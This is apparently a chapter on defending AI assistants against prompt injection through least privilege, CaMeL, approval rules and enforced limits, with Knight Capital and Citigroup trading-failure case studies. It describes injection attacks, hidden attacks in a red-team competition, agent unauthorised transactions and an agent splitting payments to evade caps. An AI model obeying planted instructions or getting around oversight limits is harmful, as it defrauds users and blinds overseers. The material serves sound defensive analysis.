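This applies least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The principle is harder to apply to an AI assistant because the assistant's task changes with every request. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company cannot open its files, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to open them either.

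Blocking the channels through which an assistant could leak data does not protect the user from a false answer. A planted instruction could still make the assistant recommend the wrong supplier, for instance. Blocking also doesn't help when the assistant's purpose is to take outside actions, such as booking travel or paying bills.

### Asking before consequential acts

For assistants like these, developers can require a person's approval before a purchase, a payment or an important message. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which more readily asks for approval without being told to. Astra's rate of data leaks hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

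These figures measure an agent's mistakes under pressure, not its resistance to attackers. They also depend on the model following the policy, which OpenAI gave it as instructions. An injection that takes over the model may stop it from asking for approval. It is safer for the payment software to refuse any transfer until it receives approval directly from a person, whatever the model has written.

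Requiring confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot leaked the data while displaying an ordinary answer, a step nobody would think needs approval.

### CaMeL, a separation enforced by software

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL in 2025 to keep untrusted text from taking control of an agent even when the model reading it is gullible. The design uses two models and an ordinary program:

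1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the emails or documents. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python, such as "find Anna's latest email, extract the meeting time, create a calendar entry".
2. The second model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values that the plan needs. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in Anna's email has nothing to act with.
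3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, carries out the plan. It labels each value with its origin and keeps the label as the value moves from step to step.
4. Before every use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It might allow a time taken from an email to go into the calendar but refuse to send the contents of a private file to an address taken from the same email.

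*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this approach as treating the model as a black box. The guarantee comes from the interpreter's rules and does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in settings such as email and banking, with attacks planted in the material. In the revised version of their paper, they report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system, or about one-twelfth fewer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this kind of reduction "comparatively modest" and notes that CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences, including spotlighting.

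Some of the drawbacks are inherent in the design. The first model cannot plan a task whose steps appear only in a document it may not read, such as Anna's list. Somebody also has to write the policies, which will block legitimate work if they are too strict and let data out if they are too loose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows, and proposes a simpler language for the plans.

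CaMeL also cannot check whether a value is true. If Anna's email gives the wrong time, the calendar entry will be wrong. Similarly, an attacker whose email gives a false bank account number can receive a payment without injecting any instructions. To prevent this, the policy would have to prohibit payments to any account number that came from an email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines a further problem that arises when several agents work together. An instruction planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another agent, so the labels have to travel between agents too. Microsoft's FIDES, a related method for single agents, also controls where information may flow instead of relying on the model's judgment.

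### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Much of the best evidence comes from people paid to break the systems. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which contestants tried to make agents do something harmful without the user noticing. The research team included staff from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 contestants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time. The result is more worrying for human oversight because the attacks had to be hidden, so a person watching the agent's reports would not have known to intervene.

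Gray Swan turned attacks from such competitions into a benchmark, and developers now publish their results on it. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures Anthropic released in July. OpenAI published its own figures in September. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its results.

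| Published in 2026 | Model | Attackers' success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| July, Anthropic's figures | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| September, OpenAI's figures | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| December, Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The three groups are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in two of them, at least partly because the tests used different attacks. Anthropic's test used 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and OpenAI's used 1,810. The table therefore does not show that Opus 5 is exactly four times as resistant as Astra. But the differences within the December group are too large to dismiss. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a company that does so has to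 supply any additional protection itself.

The tracker is more credible because Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them and keeps the test items private, so developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan works with several of the companies it ranks, though it says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings.

The success rate of an attack also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all 200 attempts in a tightly constrained coding environment. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%. A company choosing an assistant should look for its score on the kind of work the company plans to give it.

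### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Sending another email takes almost no effort, so a system that resists 99% of attacks can still be easy to break into.

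Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed 20 times in a hard one will probably keep failing. The formula therefore overestimates the success of repeated attacks on one target, though it can underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure, which a fixed set of test attacks cannot do.

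The same reasoning applies to the best models, such as Opus 5, against which 0.2% of single attempts succeeded. If attackers plant a million similar messages in inboxes and web pages and models like it read them all, about 2,000 will work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that rates like these are not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the assistant can reach and which other safeguards are in place.

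### Can anyone remove the risk?

In December 2025, David C wrote for the NCSC that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He advises organisations to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, to limit the assistant's actions with conventional software, and to plan for the attacks that get through. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Websites adopted databases long before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and years of data leaks followed. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection.

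Developers mostly agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in the same month that it may never be fully solved. When a determined attacker succeeded 1% of the time against an earlier Anthropic system, the company called this a meaningful risk and said the problem was not solved, PYMNTS reports. Developers are more optimistic about the trend. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), was more excited about Opus 5's resistance to injection than about its other scores and called it "our least prompt injectable model yet".

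The two positions are compatible, because the NCSC's claim is about what can be guaranteed, while the developers' figures measure how often attacks succeed. Progress since the NCSC's warning has been fast, and an attack that worked on most leading models in 2025 will often fail now. But attackers are improving too. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that they now use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for a low-stakes assistant, but where one successful attack could empty an account, the operator still needs a limit that holds when the model fails.

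### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives 400 invoices a month by email. It gives an AI assistant access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank, and tells it to pay whatever is due. An attacker posing as a supplier emails the company to say that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the assistant should pay the outstanding $40,000 to a new account.

If the model resists 99.8% of such messages and the attacker sends 100 of them, the formula gives an 18% chance that at least one will work. The expected loss is about $7,200 if the attacker stops after one payment. A better model would lower that figure, but the company can lower it more by changing what the assistant can do.

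The rule about privileges means that a model reading a supplier's email should be able to do only what a supplier can do. A supplier may submit an invoice but may not order a payment or edit the company's records. The company therefore lets the model fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date, and gives it no access to the bank. A conventional program checks the form against the purchase order and the delivery record. If they match, the program pays the account listed in the company's supplier register and ignores any account number in the email.

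The attacker's message now fails even if the model treats it as genuine, because an employee has to phone the supplier before changing its bank details. The employee uses a number already in the register, since the email may also contain a false phone number.

The company also limits each automatic payment to $5,000 and the daily total to $20,000. If 20 invoices a month exceed $5,000, an employee has about one to approve each working day, which is few enough to examine properly. The approval screen should take its details from the purchase order and the register, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent invoice.

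A dishonest supplier could still inflate a bill within the limits, or a criminal could get onto the register under a false name, in which case the company might lose up to $20,000 a day until somebody noticed. The design also becomes weaker if the company later lets the assistant answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid, because the assistant would then need private payment records while reading untrusted emails and sending replies. That combination made EchoLeak possible. The company could avoid it by having the conventional program look up the sender in the register and send a standard reply to the address on record, containing only that supplier's payment dates.

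## Knight Capital, a trading system left running for 45 minutes

A cap on automatic payments, like the one on the invoice assistant, protects a company only if software enforces it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on one of its accounts, but nothing halted trading when the account passed it. In 45 minutes, a faulty program built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them. The case is more useful for understanding why people leave a system running when they can see it malfunctioning than for understanding how AI models fail, because the program was conventional software that learned nothing from its inputs, and nobody had attacked it.

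### The server that missed the update

The main public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. One of its programs, SMARS, was a router. It took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more child orders, depending on where shares were available. The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Four earlier decisions and mistakes combined to make this dangerous:

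1. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where it could still run.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares of a parent order it had already bought or sold. Power Peg had relied on that count to know when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move.
3. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old code, so that the flag would switch on the new function instead.
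4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence and could not detect when a customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had this information but did not pass it to SMARS.

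Other orders, meant for trading before the market opened, had triggered a warning that morning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier, which was reason enough to ask why it had come up at all, though someone who opened an email might have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

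Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because orders were still arriving with the flag set, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a standard remedy, but it is safe only if the earlier version still works, as it did when OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Knight's earlier version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag.

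By the time Knight stopped the router, it had turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions and traded 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold across 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought across another 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

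### Why nobody disconnected it

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order.

The account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display account limits, so the person watching had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

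Knight had also not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so orders would still go out after a trader or program exceeded it. Knight knew how to build such a connection. Certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists this reliance on human monitoring among the failings behind the charges.

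That left the decision to people, and Knight had given them no procedure for a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and repair the fault, as technology teams usually do. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, someone would have had to cut off a major broker's customers on their own initiative, before anyone knew what was wrong. Staff understandably kept looking for the cause, although they could have disconnected the system without knowing it.

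An invented example shows how little certainty the decision required. Suppose that disconnecting the router needlessly would have lost Knight $2 million in business, and that five more minutes of a real fault would lose it $50 million. If p is the probability that the fault is real, disconnecting is the better choice whenever:

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 2

This holds for any probability above about 4%, so someone who thought the positions were probably legitimate should still have shut the system down. Few people will reason like this in the first minutes of a crisis, so the firm should set the rule in advance, as Microsoft could have done before launching Tay.

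In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send out erroneous orders. In compliance reviews, staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask this question about every component of every system.

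### The loss per minute and the $2 million limit

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes the system ran. That total includes everything Knight lost on the positions, so it combines the loss formula's rate of harm with its last term, the cost of undoing the damage.

The time to detect was short, at least in the sense that senior staff could see something unusual. Disconnecting a router presumably takes a few minutes at most. Nearly all of the 45 minutes therefore went on the formula's middle term, the time to decide, so a faster off switch would have saved Knight very little. A rule that made staff disconnect if they could not explain the problem within five minutes would have cut the loss to about $50 million at the average rate. It might have been lower, because the fault had probably not yet spread to the other seven servers.

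An enforced limit would have worked far better. Knight's final gross position, the total of what it had bought and what it had sold short, was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the account's $2 million limit. If the position had grown evenly, it would have increased by about $2.5 million every second and crossed the limit within the first second.

This is a simplification, because the position almost certainly grew more slowly at first, when only one server was at fault, and the SEC did not publish a minute-by-minute record. But even at a tenth of the average speed, the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds, before anyone watching a screen could have worked out what was happening.

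### What the rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure, the SEC's market access rule (15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, describes a hypothetical malfunctioning algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's fault ran for more than twenty times as long. To prevent such failures, the rule required software to check each order before it reached an exchange.

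The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A tool like PMON, which shows people what has already happened, cannot meet the requirement to reject orders, however closely people watch it.

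The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known in the industry as RTS 6. Article 12 requires a trading firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The regulation's term for this is "kill functionality", but it is narrower than a kill switch in the usual sense. At Knight, it would have cancelled the orders still waiting but left the billions of dollars in completed trades in place. The router would have sent more orders straight away unless somebody also shut it down.

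The European Commission fills much of this gap in other articles, which require arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself, a written policy on when to use the kill functionality, and a plan for managing the positions left behind. The shutdown must not create disorderly trading, so a firm has to work out its safe state beforehand. Compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever has access to the kill functionality, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

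The EU regulation never applied to Knight, an American firm that failed four years before the regulation was adopted. Comparing it with Knight's failure still helps show what each control is for.

| Control | Where required | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders that breach the firm's own risk thresholds | US and EU | A $2 million limit with no link to order entry |
| Reject duplicate orders | US | No comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it |
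| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | EU | No procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally |
| Alert staff within five seconds | EU | A monitor without alerts |
| Have a designated person review each material change | EU | One technician, no second check |
| Keep a written policy on using the kill functionality | EU | No guidance on when to disconnect |

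The limit on repeated executions fits Knight's fault especially well. If the router had stopped after 100 executions per customer order, the 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 executions, about half a percent of the actual number. Such a limit requires only a count of executions, not an estimate of what the positions are worth.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the market access rule. The threat of a fine probably added little incentive, since the firm already had far more of its own money at stake. Law360's *10 Years On SEC's Market Access Rule* (2021), a legal commentary, reports that brokers paid about $80 million in fines under the rule in its first ten years, and argues that the lack of formal guidance left firms unsure what standard they had to meet. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, still lists missing pre-trade limits and capital thresholds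 among its findings in *Market Access Rule*.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined. But in some cases nobody had clearly defined who owned those controls, and some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. Ten firms are a small sample, but this is the kind of gap that people notice only when someone has to make a decision quickly.

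### Too high, too late, or in the way

After Knight's failure, American exchanges began to offer their own kill switches, which could cut off a member that seemed out of control. Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, reported that critics expected the limits to be too high to ever take effect, or the switches to act too slowly to prevent damage. Some doubted that an exchange could tell a runaway algorithm from one that simply had a lot of orders to send.

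This last doubt is reasonable for an exchange, which sees only the orders that arrive. Knight, as the broker, was better placed because its systems held data showing that 212 orders had gone into the faulty process and millions had come out. It could have compared the two numbers without judging how busy a normal morning is.

The objection about speed is valid for monitoring. Simon Garland, of the database company Kx Systems, told Flanagan that a fast trader would already have moved on by the time a monitor could object. But the objection does not apply to a check that every order must pass before it leaves the firm. Many of the firms in the FCA's review run their checks on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit cannot get out. This adds a small delay to every order, which matters to firms that compete on speed, but they have to accept it to stay in control.

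Even a very loose limit would have prevented a disaster on Knight's scale. If the firm had found $2 million impractical and enforced a limit of $100 million instead, the router would have reached it in about 40 seconds at the average rate. Knight lost about 7% of its gross position. At the same proportion, the loss would have been around $7 million, or 1.5% of what it actually lost. A loose limit misses small faults but stops them from becoming large ones, and a firm can set it so far above ordinary activity that it rarely interrupts legitimate business.

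Automatic limits still have drawbacks. A crude cap can block a trade that would reduce a firm's risk, so it should let through orders that shrink a position. Traders who hit a limit too often will press to have it raised, and if many firms' limits halt trading at once, the market may lose its buyers. The European Commission allows firms to submit a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, once the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

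Bainbridge's argument that failures unfolding within seconds require an automatic response also applies to Knight's router. Human judgment is worth waiting for when a decision takes minutes and a minute's delay does little harm.

### What carries over to AI systems

The most useful control in this case is a limit enforced outside the faulty program, which the invoice assistant already has in its payment caps. At Knight, such a limit would have worked even if nobody knew about flags or Power Peg. This matters even more with an AI model, because the reasons for its actions may remain unclear long after the incident. Comparing inputs with outputs also works for AI agents. If a company asks an agent to answer 212 customers and it starts to send its twenty-thousandth email, a counter can stop it without checking what the emails say.

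Power Peg's dormant code also shows the risk of keeping abilities that nobody uses any more. An AI agent might similarly have an old password or a connection to a retired database, which does no harm until an unusual request leads the agent to try it. Removing such access takes little effort, and it would be sensible to do so on a schedule rather than wait for a redesign.

Other parts of the case apply less well to systems that learn. Knight's fault came from a failure to copy code to one server, which a second technician could have found by comparing the servers. A learning system can change without anyone deliberately changing it. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider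 retesting an algorithm whenever they retrain or modify a machine learning component. Because each new version may look almost the same as the last, detecting gradual change requires repeated testing against a fixed set of cases.

A count of dollars or shares is also easier to limit than most of the harm an AI system can do. If an assistant gives slightly bad medical advice to thousands of patients, there is no running total of the harm to cap at $2 million. Knight could at least sell its unwanted shares, though at a heavy loss, while harm to patients may be impossible to reverse.

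A limit would have stopped SMARS, but an agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around it, for example by splitting one large payment into several small ones. Human traders do this too, which is why ESMA says that a proper block must also prevent them from splitting up an order to avoid it. An agent's limit should therefore apply to the total over a period as well as to each action.

According to ESMA, the EU's AI Act does not currently list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although lawmakers review the list every year. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but it covers trading algorithms whether or not they learn. A firm that trades with an AI model therefore needs much the same limits and kill functionality as one that uses fixed rules.

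### Who may stop a bank's AI system

Trading firms have had rules about this for years, but banks now also use AI for lending, fraud detection and debt collection, where it is often less clear who can shut a system down. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that few banks have settled who can take a system offline, under what conditions, and who then explains the failure to the regulator. They want a named person to hold the authority, because committees tend to stall when speed matters most. In a survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% said they felt least prepared for either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators. The survey came from Duffus and May's employer, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks and benefits if they feel unprepared. The finding is still plausible, given the gaps the FCA's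 review found.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued new guidance on managing the risks of models, but they excluded generative AI and AI agents because the technology is new and changing fast. Duffus and May point out that banks remain responsible for these systems under their own risk procedures.

A named person's authority to stop an AI system can be useless for two reasons. First, banks generally buy their AI from other companies, and only the vendor may be able to switch it off. ESMA expects trading firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent or help, which would be a good clause for any bank's contract. Second, managers will hesitate to stop an AI system if the bank cannot process loans without it. Duffus and May conclude that a kill switch in this situation exists only on paper, and they recommend a tested fallback,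 such as manual processing or a simpler set of rules.

A bank might use an AI system to message borrowers who are behind on their loans. On a normal day, the system sends 2,000 messages and the bank receives 20 complaints. The bank could have ordinary software cut the system off at 3,000 messages. If complaints passed 60, the manager on duty would have 15 minutes to find an innocent explanation. Without one, the manager would have to stop the system, and would not need anyone's permission to do so. Restarting it would take two people, one of them from outside the team that runs it. While the system was off, staff would phone the few borrowers with urgent deadlines and let the rest wait. The bank would hold the password that allows the system to send messages, so it could withdraw access even if the vendor did not answer the phone.

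This arrangement would catch a surge in messages like Knight's surge in orders. It could easily miss a system that sends its usual 2,000 messages but has begun to treat one group of borrowers more harshly, particularly if those borrowers seldom complain. To detect that change, somebody has to read a sample of the messages and compare how the system treats similar people.

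## Citigroup and the pop-up with 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares created a basket worth $444 billion, clicked past hundreds of warnings and sold $1.4 billion of shares before noticing the mistake. The systems were conventional software, as at Knight, but here a person dismissed warnings rather than failing to stop a program that was visibly going wrong. The case is mainly useful for understanding how people respond to automatic warnings.

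Two British regulators investigated the bank's London trading firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly identical accounts of the morning.

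### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the bank's resulting risk, the trader set out to sell a basket of European shares, which is a set of orders in different stocks sent together. The desk's spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system, PTE. PTE accepted a basket's size as either a sum of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar amount, into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large.

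The trader did check the total. One field in PTE normally showed the basket's value at a reference price, which it took from an outside data feed. The feed was down that morning, so PTE used a price of −1 instead. It multiplied this by 58 million units and showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

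Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. PTE instead produced a plausible number when data was missing, which was less safe than leaving the field blank.

### Where the money stopped

PTE used hard blocks, which automatically refused an order and which the user could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings the user could dismiss. The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and cancelled any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. Orders that passed went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, which was to sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day.

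| Time | What happened | Orders still live | Value still live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| 08:56 | Hard blocks cancel 58 orders worth $248bn; trader overrides the soft blocks | 291 | $196bn |
| 08:56 | CitiSmart rejects 7 orders worth $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| From 08:56:40 | Selling begins; CitiSmart suspends 242 orders worth $163bn along the way | 42 | $24.6bn |
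| 09:07 | Trader sees an unexpected position | 42 | |
| 09:10:30 | Trader cancels the rest, with $1.4bn already sold | 0 | 0 |
| 09:31 | A monitoring team emails a warning | | |

The regulators give two figures for the amount blocked, and both are right. The hard blocks in PTE stopped $248 billion. The FCA's press release gives a total of $255 billion, which includes seven orders worth $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected. CitiSmart rejected those orders because of missing data and markets closed for the bank holiday, not because they were too large, so only the $248 billion can be credited to the bank's size limits.

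The trading algorithm's slowness also limited the damage. In just under 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If it had sent everything to the exchanges at once, nobody could have cancelled the orders in time.

Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Sweden's main index fell by as much as 8% before recovering most of the loss, according to Bloomberg's *Five-Minute ‘Flash Crash’ in Nordic Equity Markets Jolts Europe*. The regulators say only that the falls "coincided" with the trade. The $1.4 billion of unexpected selling on a quiet holiday morning probably contributed to them, although other traders' reactions may well have added to the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million.

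### An alert that was easy to dismiss

The pop-up at 08:56 listed 711 messages together, of which 65 reported hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. Hard-block messages outnumbered cancelled orders, presumably because some orders broke both limits. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. PTE did not require the trader to scroll. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and one click on the first dismissed all 646 soft warnings.

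The most important message was at the bottom of the list. London had a soft block on baskets with a total value above $100 million, and this basket was more than 4,000 times that limit. But the missing data feed affected this warning too. Instead of giving the total value, which the bank calls "Wave notional", it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

A second pop-up, "Final Trade Confirmation", displayed the correct total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader still clicked OK. By then the trader had checked a figure that looked correct and probably regarded the remaining pop-ups as a formality.

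Traders had learned to treat the warnings that way. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning and sent out a basket with price limits that should not have been there. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. They warned that erroneous orders might "potentially cause market disruption".

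From the trader's point of view, ignoring a frequent warning is not unreasonable. Suppose a desk sends 25,000 baskets a year, a pop-up appears for 5,000 of them, and one of those 5,000 contains a disastrous error. A trader who dismisses every pop-up unread is right 4,999 times out of 5,000. If the bank adjusted its thresholds so the pop-up appeared for only 50 baskets, including the bad one, the trader would have good reason to read it.

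### What would have stopped the order

Both regulators describe a hard block on a basket's total value as the primary control against this kind of typing error. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. The bank had never introduced it in London, where it would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it reached CitiSmart. Citigroup added the block there on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the incident.

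Limits on individual stocks cannot do the same job. With a value limit of $2 billion on each of 349 stocks, a basket could total $698 billion without breaching it. The $444 billion basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, so the limit would have stopped none of it if the money had been spread evenly. It stopped part of the basket only because the largest companies make up so much of the index. Citigroup has since cut the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just under that could still total about $87 billion.

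A hard block that compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume would also have worked. PTE already had one, set at 95%, for orders sent directly to exchanges, but had not applied it to orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this block would have stopped every order in the basket. Such a limit is useful because an order that is small for a huge company may be enormous for a little-traded one.

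The new block on total value leaves a gap. Its $4 billion limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order 50 times too large would pass. Soft blocks have to catch errors in this range, and they need a better design than a list of warnings with one button. PTE could have shown the total at the top, listed the largest breaches first, and blocked the order if it could not calculate the total.

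The system could also have required the trader to type the basket's intended value in dollars. The trader would have entered 58 million, PTE would have compared that with $444 billion, and the mistake would have been obvious. But if the trader had only had to retype the quantity, he or she would probably have entered 58 million again, matching the original error.

### Why the trader noticed before the monitors

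Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk monitored orders from the bank's own traders, but it was understaffed and one post had been vacant for a year. Its staff were on leave on 2 May. At 08:48, eight minutes before the selling began, the team handed its work to a desk that normally monitored orders from outside clients.

Within six seconds, 284 alerts appeared on that desk's monitoring screen, each for an order of more than $25 million. The screen showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. The PRA concluded that a call to the trader could have led to an immediate cancellation. But the alerts did not stop the orders, and the covering desk was busy with clients asking about the falling market. Its staff phoned other desks and checked newswires to find the cause, although the evidence was on their own system. They learned the cause from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled.

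A second team used separate software to monitor for disorderly markets. The software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a position of about +$1.1 billion, but it showed −$800 million, and the figure was changing fast. The trader went back to PTE, found the basket and cancelled it after several attempts.

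At Knight, most of the delay came from deciding what to do, whereas Citigroup spent about ten of the 14 minutes detecting the error and the rest finding the basket and cancelling it. At the average selling rate of about $100 million a minute, cancelling at 09:00 would have left the bank with about $340 million of unwanted sales instead of $1.4 billion.

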